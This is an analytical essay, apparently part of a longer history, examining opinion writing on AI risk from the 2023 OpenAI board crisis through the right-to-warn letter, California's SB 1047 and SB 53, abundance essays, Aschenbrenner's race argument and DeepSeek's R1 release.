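Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best things a person can do. Toner and McCauley both had ties to the movement. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared the affair to the collapse a year earlier of a company run by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who had been the movement's most famous donor. Orlowski (2023), in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, asked how "such a mad, apocalyptic ideology" had gained so much influence. The Daily Beast ran an opinion piece titled *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*.

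Andrew Stuttaford (2023) made this case at greater length in his National Review column *AI*. He argued that because the independent directors held no equity, they had no reason to care whether investors lost everything, and that their mission gave them a reason not to. Employees wrote in their letter that the board had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Stuttaford accepted that there were legitimate worries about AI, but he thought that "apocalypticism ought to have no place in a board room." He wanted AI companies to adopt ordinary corporate structures and pursue returns for shareholders, within rules set by government. He also doubted that the staff were as frightened as people said, because workers who expected AI to end the world would hardly have threatened to build it at Microsoft.

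The inference about the staff is weak, because people can fear a technology and still think it safer in the hands of colleagues they trust. They can also want to sell their shares. Stuttaford's point about accountability is stronger. Nobody elected the directors, and the public had no way to check their judgment of what would benefit humanity. Klein had reached nearly the same conclusion from an opposing position. Both wanted governments to make decisions about humanity's interests, though Stuttaford asked for "guardrails rather than roadblocks" and Klein was looking for an off button.

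Columnists who blamed effective altruism assumed they knew why the board had acted. Reporting since then points mostly to distrust of Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, in which directors came to believe that he had misled them, including about which changes to GPT-4 a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved. Their complaint was about his honesty, though it concerned safety. The vote also fits poorly with the theory that the movement was to blame, because the outside directors needed the vote of Sutskever, a founder of the company, and D'Angelo, who had voted with them, kept his seat on the new board. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* addressed the question the week of the crisis, in response to a Semafor article that blamed the movement's inexperience and insularity.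 The theory persisted, and a later City Journal column described effective altruists inside OpenAI as an elite who trusted only themselves with AI.

Tyler Cowen published *Sam Altman's Ouster and the AI Safety Debate* (Cowen, 2023) the day after the firing, when almost nothing was known about it. He linked the dismissal to the question of whether AI would kill everyone, and told readers that AI was no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, stray asteroids or nuclear war. Nuclear war is an odd example to reassure readers with, because it is far more likely than a large asteroid strike and governments spend heavily on preventing it.

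### The safety staff leave

In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control systems smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had at the time. In May 2024 both men resigned within hours of each other. Days later, in a widely read series of posts on X, Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a competitor.

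His complaint was more useful to columnists than the board's had been, because it was specific and came from the man who had run the team. OpenAI responded by forming a Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat noted that the committee included many of the current directors and was announced alongside the news that OpenAI had begun training its next frontier model. People kept leaving, and in August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He did not think they had coordinated. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. This is one former employee's count, but if it is even roughly right, the check that Labenz had hoped for was weakening, because the people most likely to object were also the most likely to leave.

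On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed. The signers argued that companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their systems but had only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell the public. They wrote that until governments exercised real oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out. Whistleblower laws mostly protected people who reported crimes, but much of what worried the signers was legal.

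They asked the companies for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish critics by taking away "any vested economic benefit", which for most staff would mean their shares;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff raise such concerns publicly as well, provided they protect trade secrets;
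- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth would have been the hardest for a company to accept, because it leaves employees to judge when the other channels have failed. The list of signatures supports the claim about fear. According to Time, eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Six of those eleven withheld their names, including all four who still worked there.

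Roose broke the story in the Times the same day, in a news report about a group of insiders who described a culture of recklessness and secrecy at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told him that the company was "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. The report included one concrete allegation, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. Later reporting, which Zvi covered in detail in *OpenAI #16*, confirmed it. The letter itself named no incident, a problem Newton raised in the title of his Platformer newsletter, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signers could answer that their agreements prevented them from saying more, which was their complaint, but readers still had to take the danger on trust. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business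 and Human Rights, recommended Roose's article and told readers to press their members of Congress for regulation.

### Four directors in The Economist

Toner and McCauley had published a guest essay in The Economist on May 26, nine days before the letter. They stood by Altman's firing, which they said followed from the board's duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission", as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They saw Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs for OpenAI's experiment in governing itself. They concluded that no company could reliably govern itself under the pressure of profit, and that governments had to regulate.

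Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine on May 30. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) described a week of "dueling op-eds". They rejected the former directors' claims and described Altman as "highly forthcoming". They relied mainly on an external review by the law firm WilmerHale, which they said had found no safety concerns that warranted his removal, as Benzinga's *Larry Summers, Bret Taylor Defend Sam Altman As 'Highly Forthcoming'* reported. They agreed that AI needed effective regulation.

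The review answers less than Taylor and Summers suggested. Toner and McCauley had claimed that they could not trust what Altman told them, not that an unsafe product forced them to act, so a finding about product safety does not address that claim. In its summary of the review, in March 2024, OpenAI said that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing, that the old board had acted within its discretion, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The company never released a full report, so readers had to rely on directors who owed their seats to his return. The former directors also had an interest in being proved right, and they had passed up the chance to explain themselves in November, when an explanation might have kept the staff from revolting.

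Gary Marcus defended the former directors in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He argued that they had acted in good faith, because they gave up their seats and restored Altman when the alternative was the end of the company. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought they had wanted to destroy OpenAI. It also supports Klein's case, because it means the directors would not shut the company down even when they had the power to.

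Taylor and Summers replied that OpenAI was behaving well, but they did not dispute the former directors' central claim that companies cannot be relied on to restrain themselves.

### What became of extinction

Most of these writers had moved from framing AI risk as extinction to framing it as a problem of corporate governance, meaning who controls a company and whom those people answer to. Klein's argument would be nearly as strong if the risk of extinction were zero, since a company that nobody can stop is a problem with any powerful product. Zitron's and Pistor's complaints would also still apply. In the right-to-warn letter, extinction appears once, at the end of a list that starts with inequality, and a chemical company's employees could have made the same four demands.

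Roose kept more of the fear of extinction in his writing. In his November column he used it to explain what one side was fighting for, and in June he reported that Kokotajlo put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 percent. But that figure was part of a description of a man who had left his job, and the news was about secrecy and haste. Fear of extinction was most prominent in columns by people who rejected it. Cowen, Orlowski and Stuttaford all put it near the center of their columns and treated it as a mistake that had nearly wrecked a valuable company.

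The change helped worried writers in some ways. Columnists can check votes, contracts and resignations, unlike a probability of doom, and a reader who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still object to gagging employees. The change also let writers avoid the hardest question in the spring's debate, which was what evidence should make anyone stop. The signers of the June letter wanted employees to be free to raise an alarm but did not say what a company or a government should do in response.

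## Summer 2024: opinion writing on California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. He wrote it with input from the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, as CJR noted that August. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Much of the opinion writing before the veto described rules that the bill did not contain.

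### What the bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill also applied to developers who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning they trained it further to adapt it, if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation.

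Before training began, a developer had to write a safety plan that explained how it would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down. It had to publish the plan, with trade secrets blacked out, and follow it. It needed the ability to stop training and to switch off every copy of the model under its control. From 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor each year. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing, or materially enabling, a "critical harm", which meant one of the following:

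- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- conduct by a model with little human supervision that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and that causes mass casualties or the same amount of damage;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

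Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Only the state attorney general and employees facing retaliation could sue under the bill. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

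Under SB 1047, employees could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm to the attorney general or the labor commissioner even if their company had broken no law. This addressed one complaint in the right-to-warn letter, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI* (2024) reported that an Assembly committee had recommended stronger protection shortly after the letter came out. The signers had also wanted protection for employees who took their warnings to the public, but the bill did not provide it.

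Wiener softened the bill in August. He dropped the penalty of perjury for false safety statements, replaced a planned regulatory division with a nine-member board, and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". He also narrowed the attorney general's power to act against negligent practices before any harm occurred. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), this last change was the most significant, and Anthropic had asked for it. Brookings slightly overstated the change when it concluded that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The final text set a similar condition for the large fines but not for court orders.

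### Li and Bengio

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the godmother of AI, published the most influential attack on the bill in Fortune on August 6. Li (2024) predicted that it would punish developers, shackle open-source software and cripple university research. She objected that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" could not predict every possible use of their models. But the bill required developers to take care against only a few kinds of catastrophe, and it covered only those who had spent far more than a budding coder could afford.

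Li's argument about open models centered on what she called the "kill switch". She wrote that people would hesitate to build on a program if someone could delete it. In July Wiener had told Kelsey Piper (2024), a senior writer at Vox, that he had already amended the bill so that developers did not have to be able to shut down copies they no longer possessed. Brookings found the wording less clear than Wiener suggested, because one clause still applied the shutdown requirement to "a covered model" without qualification. The August amendments fixed this, so Li's reading, though possible when she wrote, was wrong by the time the legislature voted.

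She conceded that academic models fell below the threshold. Her better point about universities was that students learn on models whose weights anyone can download, and might lose access to them. Piper raised a related worry with Wiener, that fear of liability would make Meta less willing to release its Llama models. Quoting the bill could not refute this prediction about Meta's behavior. Brookings agreed that the bill would make open release harder if a jury thought it careless to publish a dangerous model. People could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

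Yoshua Bengio replied in the same magazine nine days later with *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024). He called the bill a "bare minimum" and pointed out that its requirements resembled promises the companies had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He gave the example of an open model that people were using to generate child pornography at massive scale, against the developer's terms of use, and that the developer could not withdraw.

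Bengio wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework", but he also praised the bill for relying on developers' own assessments of risk. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the bill also included yearly audits. He was right that the shutdown rule covered only models under a developer's control. His claim that the bill would not hamper start-ups was weaker, because it overlooked small companies that build on other people's open models.

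Fortune (2024) reported that Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, which the note introducing her essay did not mention. A note under Bengio's essay disclosed that Wiener's office had helped to arrange it. These connections do not make either writer's argument wrong. World Labs was also unlikely, given its size, to spend $100 million on training one model.

In a letter quoted by GZERO Media, Hinton, Bengio and several colleagues told California's leaders that there were fewer regulations on potentially catastrophic AI systems than on "sandwich shops or hairdressers". The comparison works for licenses and inspections, but anyone harmed by a careless AI company could already sue it. Researchers at Caltech objected in another letter that nobody could guarantee a model's safety. The bill at the time required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as short of certainty.

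### Who should pay

Newton asked in his Platformer column *Kill AI Bill* whether people should blame the AI or its user when an AI causes harm. Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project, compared AI to a kitchen knife, which can cut an onion or stab a person, and said that governments should not put an off switch on it. In Vox's *The AI safety bill Big Tech hates has passed the California legislature*, Piper compared cars with search engines. The maker of an unusually dangerous and untested car will probably have to pay if it kills people, but search engines, as CJR summarized her argument, carry no such liability for what users do with them.

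Thrun's comparison ignores scale, since a kitchen knife cannot kill thousands of people at once. Piper's is more useful because it identifies what courts had not decided. Wiener replied to her that liability already existed and was much broader than anything in his bill, because any victim could sue under ordinary law. This was true but incomplete, because the bill left those lawsuits in place and also let the attorney general sue.

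Many opponents exaggerated the penalties. Y Combinator, the start-up investor, promoted the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings replied that perjury requires knowingly stating something false, and Wiener removed the perjury clause anyway. After that, From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* warned of fines large enough to bankrupt "any individual or small company". The fines applied only to developers who had spent at least $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one. For a model just above the main threshold, the largest first fine was about $10 million, though damages could have added to it.

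CJR also misstated the bill's definition of critical harm. Its summary included any act by a model that caused death or property damage and would be a crime if a person committed it, but left out the condition of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. This made the bill look far broader than it was.

Some supporters thought the bill was too weak. Law professor Gabriel Weil argued in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that developers should pay for the harm their systems cause even when nobody could have foreseen the specific danger. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus accepted that the amendments had weakened the bill but wanted it as a deterrent, and he feared that its defeat would discourage every later attempt to regulate AI.

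Piper told Wiener that the bill was "wildly popular everywhere except in Silicon Valley", citing a poll in which 77 percent of Californians supported it. The Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill, had commissioned a poll with that result. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favor when it asked about a law that would make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. Both polls mostly measured how people reacted to the pollster's description of the bill.

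### Sacramento or Washington

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill. They argued it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products", though the bill required only reasonable care. Lofgren also thought that little evidence supported the bill and that the federal government should handle some of the issues it covered. Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" and, as Fortune (2024) reported, sided with Li. Wiener wanted Pelosi's seat, which gave her another possible reason to oppose him.

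Newspaper editorials divided on the same question. The Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024) supported the bill. The Financial Times preferred national rules. After the veto, the Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re* (2024) agreed that national rules would be better but argued that states could not wait for a distracted Congress. Bengio had made the same point in August. In a guest essay for the Los Angeles Times, the security scholar Herbert Lin (2024) called on Newsom to sign the bill despite its imperfections because it would be only the beginning of regulation.

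Wiener stressed that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, including a company in Miami. Critics objected that one state would therefore be setting rules for the country. The bill would not apply where it conflicted with federal law, but no conflicting federal law existed in 2024, so this concession did not limit California.

### Where extinction went

Bengio and Li had argued at length about a bill partly inspired by fear of extinction, but neither used the word "extinction". Other opponents were more willing to mention it. In April, on his blog, Tyler Cowen published an email from the policy analyst Dean Ball, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (Ball, 2024). Ball wrote that the bill served a small group who believed AI threatened humanity's existence, and called its contents "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". His examples included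 model weights that "escape" from data centers.

Ball was right about that example. Even the final text would have required developers to report the "escape of the model weights" within 72 hours, along with incidents in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. The law professor Lawrence Lessig answered this line of attack in The Nation (2024). He wrote that the bill was not directly concerned with existential risks, and that companies opposing it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, claimed to believe that their own models might soon be capable of the more practical harms it did address.

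Supporters had good reasons to keep extinction out of the argument. Wiener needed votes from legislators who did not fear it, and told Piper, "I'm not a doomer in any respect." Courts also need a defendant and a measurable loss. But liability is a poor remedy for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. In August, Wiener cut back the penalties for careless practices that had not yet caused harm. Those penalties mattered most to people who feared that the first disaster might cause extinction.

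Few regular newspaper columnists took part. Of the ten writers who recur in this history, none led the argument on either side, and Cowen's part was to publish Ball's email. Piper, Newton and Marcus all wrote about the bill for publications or newsletters where they appeared regularly, as did Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute. Rinehart had already covered the subject in May and August when he wrote *California’s SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (Rinehart, 2024). Li, Bengio, Lessig, Lin and Weil were all outside contributors. This is not a full count, but it fits a dispute over technical questions such as the definition of fine-tuning, which suit specialists better than a national columnist, particularly in the summer of a presidential election.

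### The veto and SB 53

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's size thresholds. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Semafor's *The brewing storm over California’s AI bill* had made a similar criticism in August. The objection was sound, because no regulator could have extended the bill to a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

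Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. This objection called for narrower rules, although his first had called for wider ones. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, rejecting two arguments that many opponents had relied on.

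Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blamed the veto on an industry that did not want to be liable for the harm its models caused. The expert report that followed gives this explanation some support. Newsom asked Li and other experts to recommend a new approach. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, their report mostly mirrored the policies he had vetoed but did not seriously discuss legal liability.

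Wiener's next bill, SB 53, also left out liability for catastrophes. It required companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans for their most capable models and follow them. The revenue test exempted small companies without an estimate of training costs. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers to the government. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect the following January, amid a federal fight over whether to override state AI laws.

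Vox grouped SB 53 with SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act as the first three state bills aimed specifically at catastrophic risk from AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025, on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, which set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems. SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, would have made audits mandatory.

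## Late 2024 to January 2025: abundance, DeepSeek and the race with China

Six days before Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Sam Altman posted an essay called "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website. He thought people might have superintelligence "in a few thousand days" and expected it to help them fix the climate, settle space and discover all of physics. He warned mainly of a shortage of chips and electricity, which he wrote would lead nations to fight wars over AI and leave it mostly serving the rich. Altman, who in May 2023 had signed a statement that put AI beside nuclear war as a threat to humanity, was now calling for more AI sooner.

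Others wanted faster AI development because they feared that China would build advanced AI first. By January 2025, columnists were largely writing about this argument and the one about abundance instead of extinction. That month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that made the race with China front-page news.

### The case for abundance

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a fuller case for AI's benefits that October in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024). He wrote that fear was not enough to motivate people and that "we need hope as well". He imagined a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that could each work alone for days, and called it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

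Amodei acknowledged that the speed of cell growth, the need for equipment, and laws and habits would limit how fast such a system could work. But he thought that a small number of researchers had made most of the great discoveries in biology, and that many of those discoveries could have come years earlier. More talent might therefore multiply the rate of discovery by ten, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He expected cures for most cancers, control of nearly all infectious disease and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan.

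The tenfold figure is a guess, and everything else in the biology section depends on it. Amodei answered the objection that clinical trials take years by arguing that they are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. That is partly true, as the speed of the Covid vaccines suggests, but nobody can show that a drug extends life to 150 without waiting a long time.

Tyler Cowen liked AI far more than most columnists did, but he expected much less from it. In early 2025 he guessed that it would add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, because hospitals, schools and governments would be slow to adopt it.

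Amodei was still worried about AI. He wrote in his 2024 essay that he usually talked about risks because they were the only thing standing between people and the future it described. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the 38-page sequel he published in January 2026 about what could go wrong. The 2024 essay is better evidence that AI executives had changed their emphasis than that they had changed their beliefs.

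Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson came to abundance by another route, before ChatGPT existed. In 2021 Klein called for a liberalism that builds more, and in January 2022 Thompson wrote about an "abundance agenda" in The Atlantic. Their book, *Abundance*, published on March 18, 2025, argued that Americans had chosen scarcity. In their account, rules that liberals wrote to stop bad projects now also stop good ones, so California can't finish a railway and cities can't add homes. They also said scientists spend much of their time applying for grants.

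AI has a small part in the book. It opens in an imagined 2050, when workers finish a week's work in a few days and everyone shares the profits because AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity. Klein and Thompson gave much more space to zoning than to how a country would share those profits. Klein was more worried in his January 12, 2025, column, "Now Is the Time of Monsters", which listed the arrival of AI among the things America was unprepared for.

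The book and the two executives' essays share the abundance view that government is an obstacle because it withholds permits, power lines and drug approvals. By contrast, writers who feared extinction wanted government to restrain AI developers. A reader who accepted the abundance view would see little reason for a legislature to take up SB 1047.

### Aschenbrenner and the race

On June 4, 2024, the day the right-to-warn letter appeared, Leopold Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay, "Situational Awareness". He had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team until April, when the company fired him over an alleged leak. He had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted, so he stood to gain if investors believed him.

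He estimated that the computing power companies used for training had been growing about tenfold every two years, and that better algorithms added about as much again. Companies were also learning to turn chatbots into agents that could use tools and finish long tasks. In four years these gains had taken OpenAI's models from, as he put it, a preschooler to a bright high school student. He predicted that another jump of the same size by 2027 would produce a system able to do an AI researcher's job. Laboratories would then run millions of copies and make a decade of progress in a year or less.

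He then argued that a country with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. America led, he wrote, but its laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them. He wanted military-grade security, a huge expansion of the electricity supply and, by 2027 or 2028, a government project to build the technology. He also argued that a lead of a year or two would give Americans time to make the system safe, whereas in a close race nobody would dare to pause.

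The race framing borrowed much from the extinction framing. Aschenbrenner took seriously the chance that people would lose control of AI systems, and used it as a reason to get ahead of China.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's timetable rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The objection was fair, because a trend that has held for four years can still stop. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, later found the forecasts more accurate on computing and energy than on politics. Governments did not take over the laboratories, and Washington loosened some export controls that Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten.

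His case reached the opinion pages largely through guest essays by executives. Altman wrote in The Washington Post in July 2024 that either democracies or authoritarian states would shape AI, with no third option. On January 6, 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called in The Wall Street Journal for stronger controls on selling chips to China. Amodei had set out the strategy in October, calling it an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would take the lead in AI, deny its rivals chips, and offer the benefits to countries that joined.

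Washington had its own reasons to accept the idea of an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to the Biden administration's chip controls of October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The officials behind the controls included Jason Matheny, who had once researched existential risk at Oxford, and Ben Buchanan, later a guest on Klein's podcast.

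Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the institute behind the pause letter, called the entente fundamentally flawed and against America's security interests. He argued that winning a race to superintelligence is worthwhile only if the winner can control it, and nobody yet knew how. Supporters of the entente could answer that a lead would give the leader time to learn, though a lead of only a few months would be too short.

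Thomas Friedman argued for cooperation. In *What I learned most from my trip to China*, Friedman (2024) called for a new version of the 1972 agreement that had opened relations between America and China. He wanted the two countries to write rules for AI together and require everyone else to follow them. The rules would require every system to contain algorithms that kept criminals from misusing it and kept it from destroying its makers, but no one knew how to write such algorithms. He also described AGI as "a sentient machine", which confused feeling with ability.

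### What DeepSeek released

Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund trader, founded DeepSeek in 2023. The company released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. R1 was a reasoning model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had introduced o1, the first well-known one, four months earlier and kept its training method secret.

DeepSeek's researchers published their training method. They started from V3, an ordinary chatbot model the company had released in December, and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model tried each problem many times, and the training reinforced whatever had led to correct answers. The team trained an early version, R1-Zero, without examples of good reasoning, but its reasoning still grew longer and it began to check its own steps. Its output also mixed languages and was hard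 to read, so the team added a small set of readable examples and more rounds of training to produce R1.

DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 edition of a mathematics contest for strong American high school students, and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2. R1 trailed o1 slightly on graduate-level science questions. Anyone could download R1's weights and build products on them, and DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price for o1. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* presented it as a puzzle that a small newcomer had caught up in months when people in the industry had been discussing single training runs that would cost $100 billion.

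On Sunday, January 26, the investor Marc Andreessen posted that "DeepSeek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment," the line that opens *Into the deep* (Booth and Milmo, 2025). On Monday Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost about $589 billion in market value, a fall of nearly 17 percent. *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* (Tom's Hardware) cited a report that no company had ever lost so much in a day. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American companies and said cheaper methods were a good thing (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*).

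### What $5.6 million paid for

The $5.576 million figure that frightened investors was for a different model, V3. In December DeepSeek's researchers had reported that V3's final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, and they calculated the cost by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. In the same passage they warned that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs.

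It also left out salaries, data, the purchase of the chips and the training of R1, which did not exist yet. In September 2025 the company's researchers reported that the extra training for R1 had cost $294,000, a figure that again covered only the computing.

ICLE's *3 policy lessons from the DeepSeek panic* contrasted the "originally claimed" $6 million with later estimates of more than $1 billion in total spending. The two figures are not comparable, because the larger one covers the company's servers and operations, while the $6 million covers one successful training run on some of those servers. DeepSeek had not claimed to have built its whole business for $6 million, though many headlines gave that impression.

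A fair comparison is between the costs of two final training runs. Amodei's January essay, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", said that a comparable Anthropic model from 2024 had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Since the cost of reaching a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, he thought V3 was roughly on trend. As a competitor, Amodei had reason to play V3 down. So did Google's head of AI, who called the cost claims exaggerated, as Om Malik (2025) reported. Still, Amodei's arithmetic is sound if his company's figure is right, and DeepSeek's engineers had done well with limited chips.

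### What the columnists concluded

Kevin Roose's January 28 column, "Why DeepSeek Could Change What Silicon Valley Believes About A.I.", was mostly about how R1 had shaken the beliefs that only companies with enormous budgets could build the best models, that bigger models were always better, and that American laboratories were comfortably ahead of Chinese ones. He also asked whether the government needed to redesign its export controls. Axios' *DeepSeek erodes AI industry's "size is everything" faith* (2025) made the same point about scale that day.

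Events went against the strong version of this argument about spending. Nvidia was worth far more by the end of 2025 than before the crash. The largest American technology companies increased their data center budgets that year, and 17 months after R1, Fortune (2026) still described American AI as a matter of massive data centers and billion-dollar bets. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in December 2025 that their latest model knew less about the world than the best American ones because they had trained it with less computing power.

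Altman's explanation, in his February 2025 essay "Three Observations", was that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each equal gain costs many times more than the last. Meanwhile, the price of any fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year. DeepSeek's efficiency fits the second rule and doesn't change the first. Cheaper AI also attracts more users, which increases demand for chips. Altman was raising money at the time, but spending over the next two years was mostly consistent with his argument.

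Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *China's AI, DeepSeek, could deep-six Silicon Valley* (2025) made a narrower claim that held up better. She described an AI executive who, asked at a private dinner what protected his company from competitors, said that nobody else had raised as many billions. Olson thought this shortsighted. DeepSeek had matched expensive models cheaply, and other companies later did the same. Meta, which she described as panicking, went on to spend more and still fell behind.

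Export controls divided the columnists most. The conservative columnist Ben Shapiro (2025), in *The Chinese Sputnik*, thought China had found a way around the sanctions by cutting the cost of development. He closed the column, which The Patriot Post (2025) carried, by declaring that "America cannot afford to lose the AI race" and telling Americans to win the war. In Bloomberg on January 9, before R1 came out, Cowen (2025) wrote in *China's DeepSeek Shows Why Trump's Trade War Will Be Hard to Win* that the controls had hampered China's use of the best chips but had also sped up the development of AI that did without them. He did not know whether the tradeoff would prove worth it.

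Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist and Times columnist, went much further, dismissing the whole policy of containment as "largely nonsense" and a "self-serving fiction" in a column that The Salt Lake Tribune ran as *The dangerous A.I. nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for* (2025). She argued that inspectors could limit nuclear weapons because bombs need rare materials and a few specialists, but the ideas behind AI are decades old and widely known. Once a company has paid to train a model, she wrote, anyone who gets the weights can copy them for almost nothing. She concluded that the industry had frightened politicians into holding back its competitors.

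R1 is weak evidence for or against the export controls. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, and DeepSeek could buy it legally until Washington closed the gap in October 2023. So V3 shows what good engineers could do with chips the rules failed to block. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the chip ban, not money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next major model after failing to train it on Chinese chips. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, had already predicted in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* that America's advantage in computing might still give it the best models, though even second place would bring China great military and economic power.

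Tufekci was right that controls can't keep a capability secret for good, but if she meant that they do nothing, she was wrong. A year's delay matters to anyone who thinks, as Aschenbrenner did, that a year could be decisive.

Tufekci's case was stronger on open models. Kenan Malik (2025) made a similar one in his column for The Observer in London, *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, arguing that cheap open models might spread control of AI more widely and that the Sputnik comparison mainly revealed American neuroses. Altman conceded at the end of January that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, and in August the company released two models with downloadable weights. But Tufekci's image of a model on a USB stick, plugged into one laptop after another, suits only the small versions of R1. The full model has 671 billion parameters and needs a rack of expensive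 hardware, so it was mostly other companies that gained the freedom to run it.

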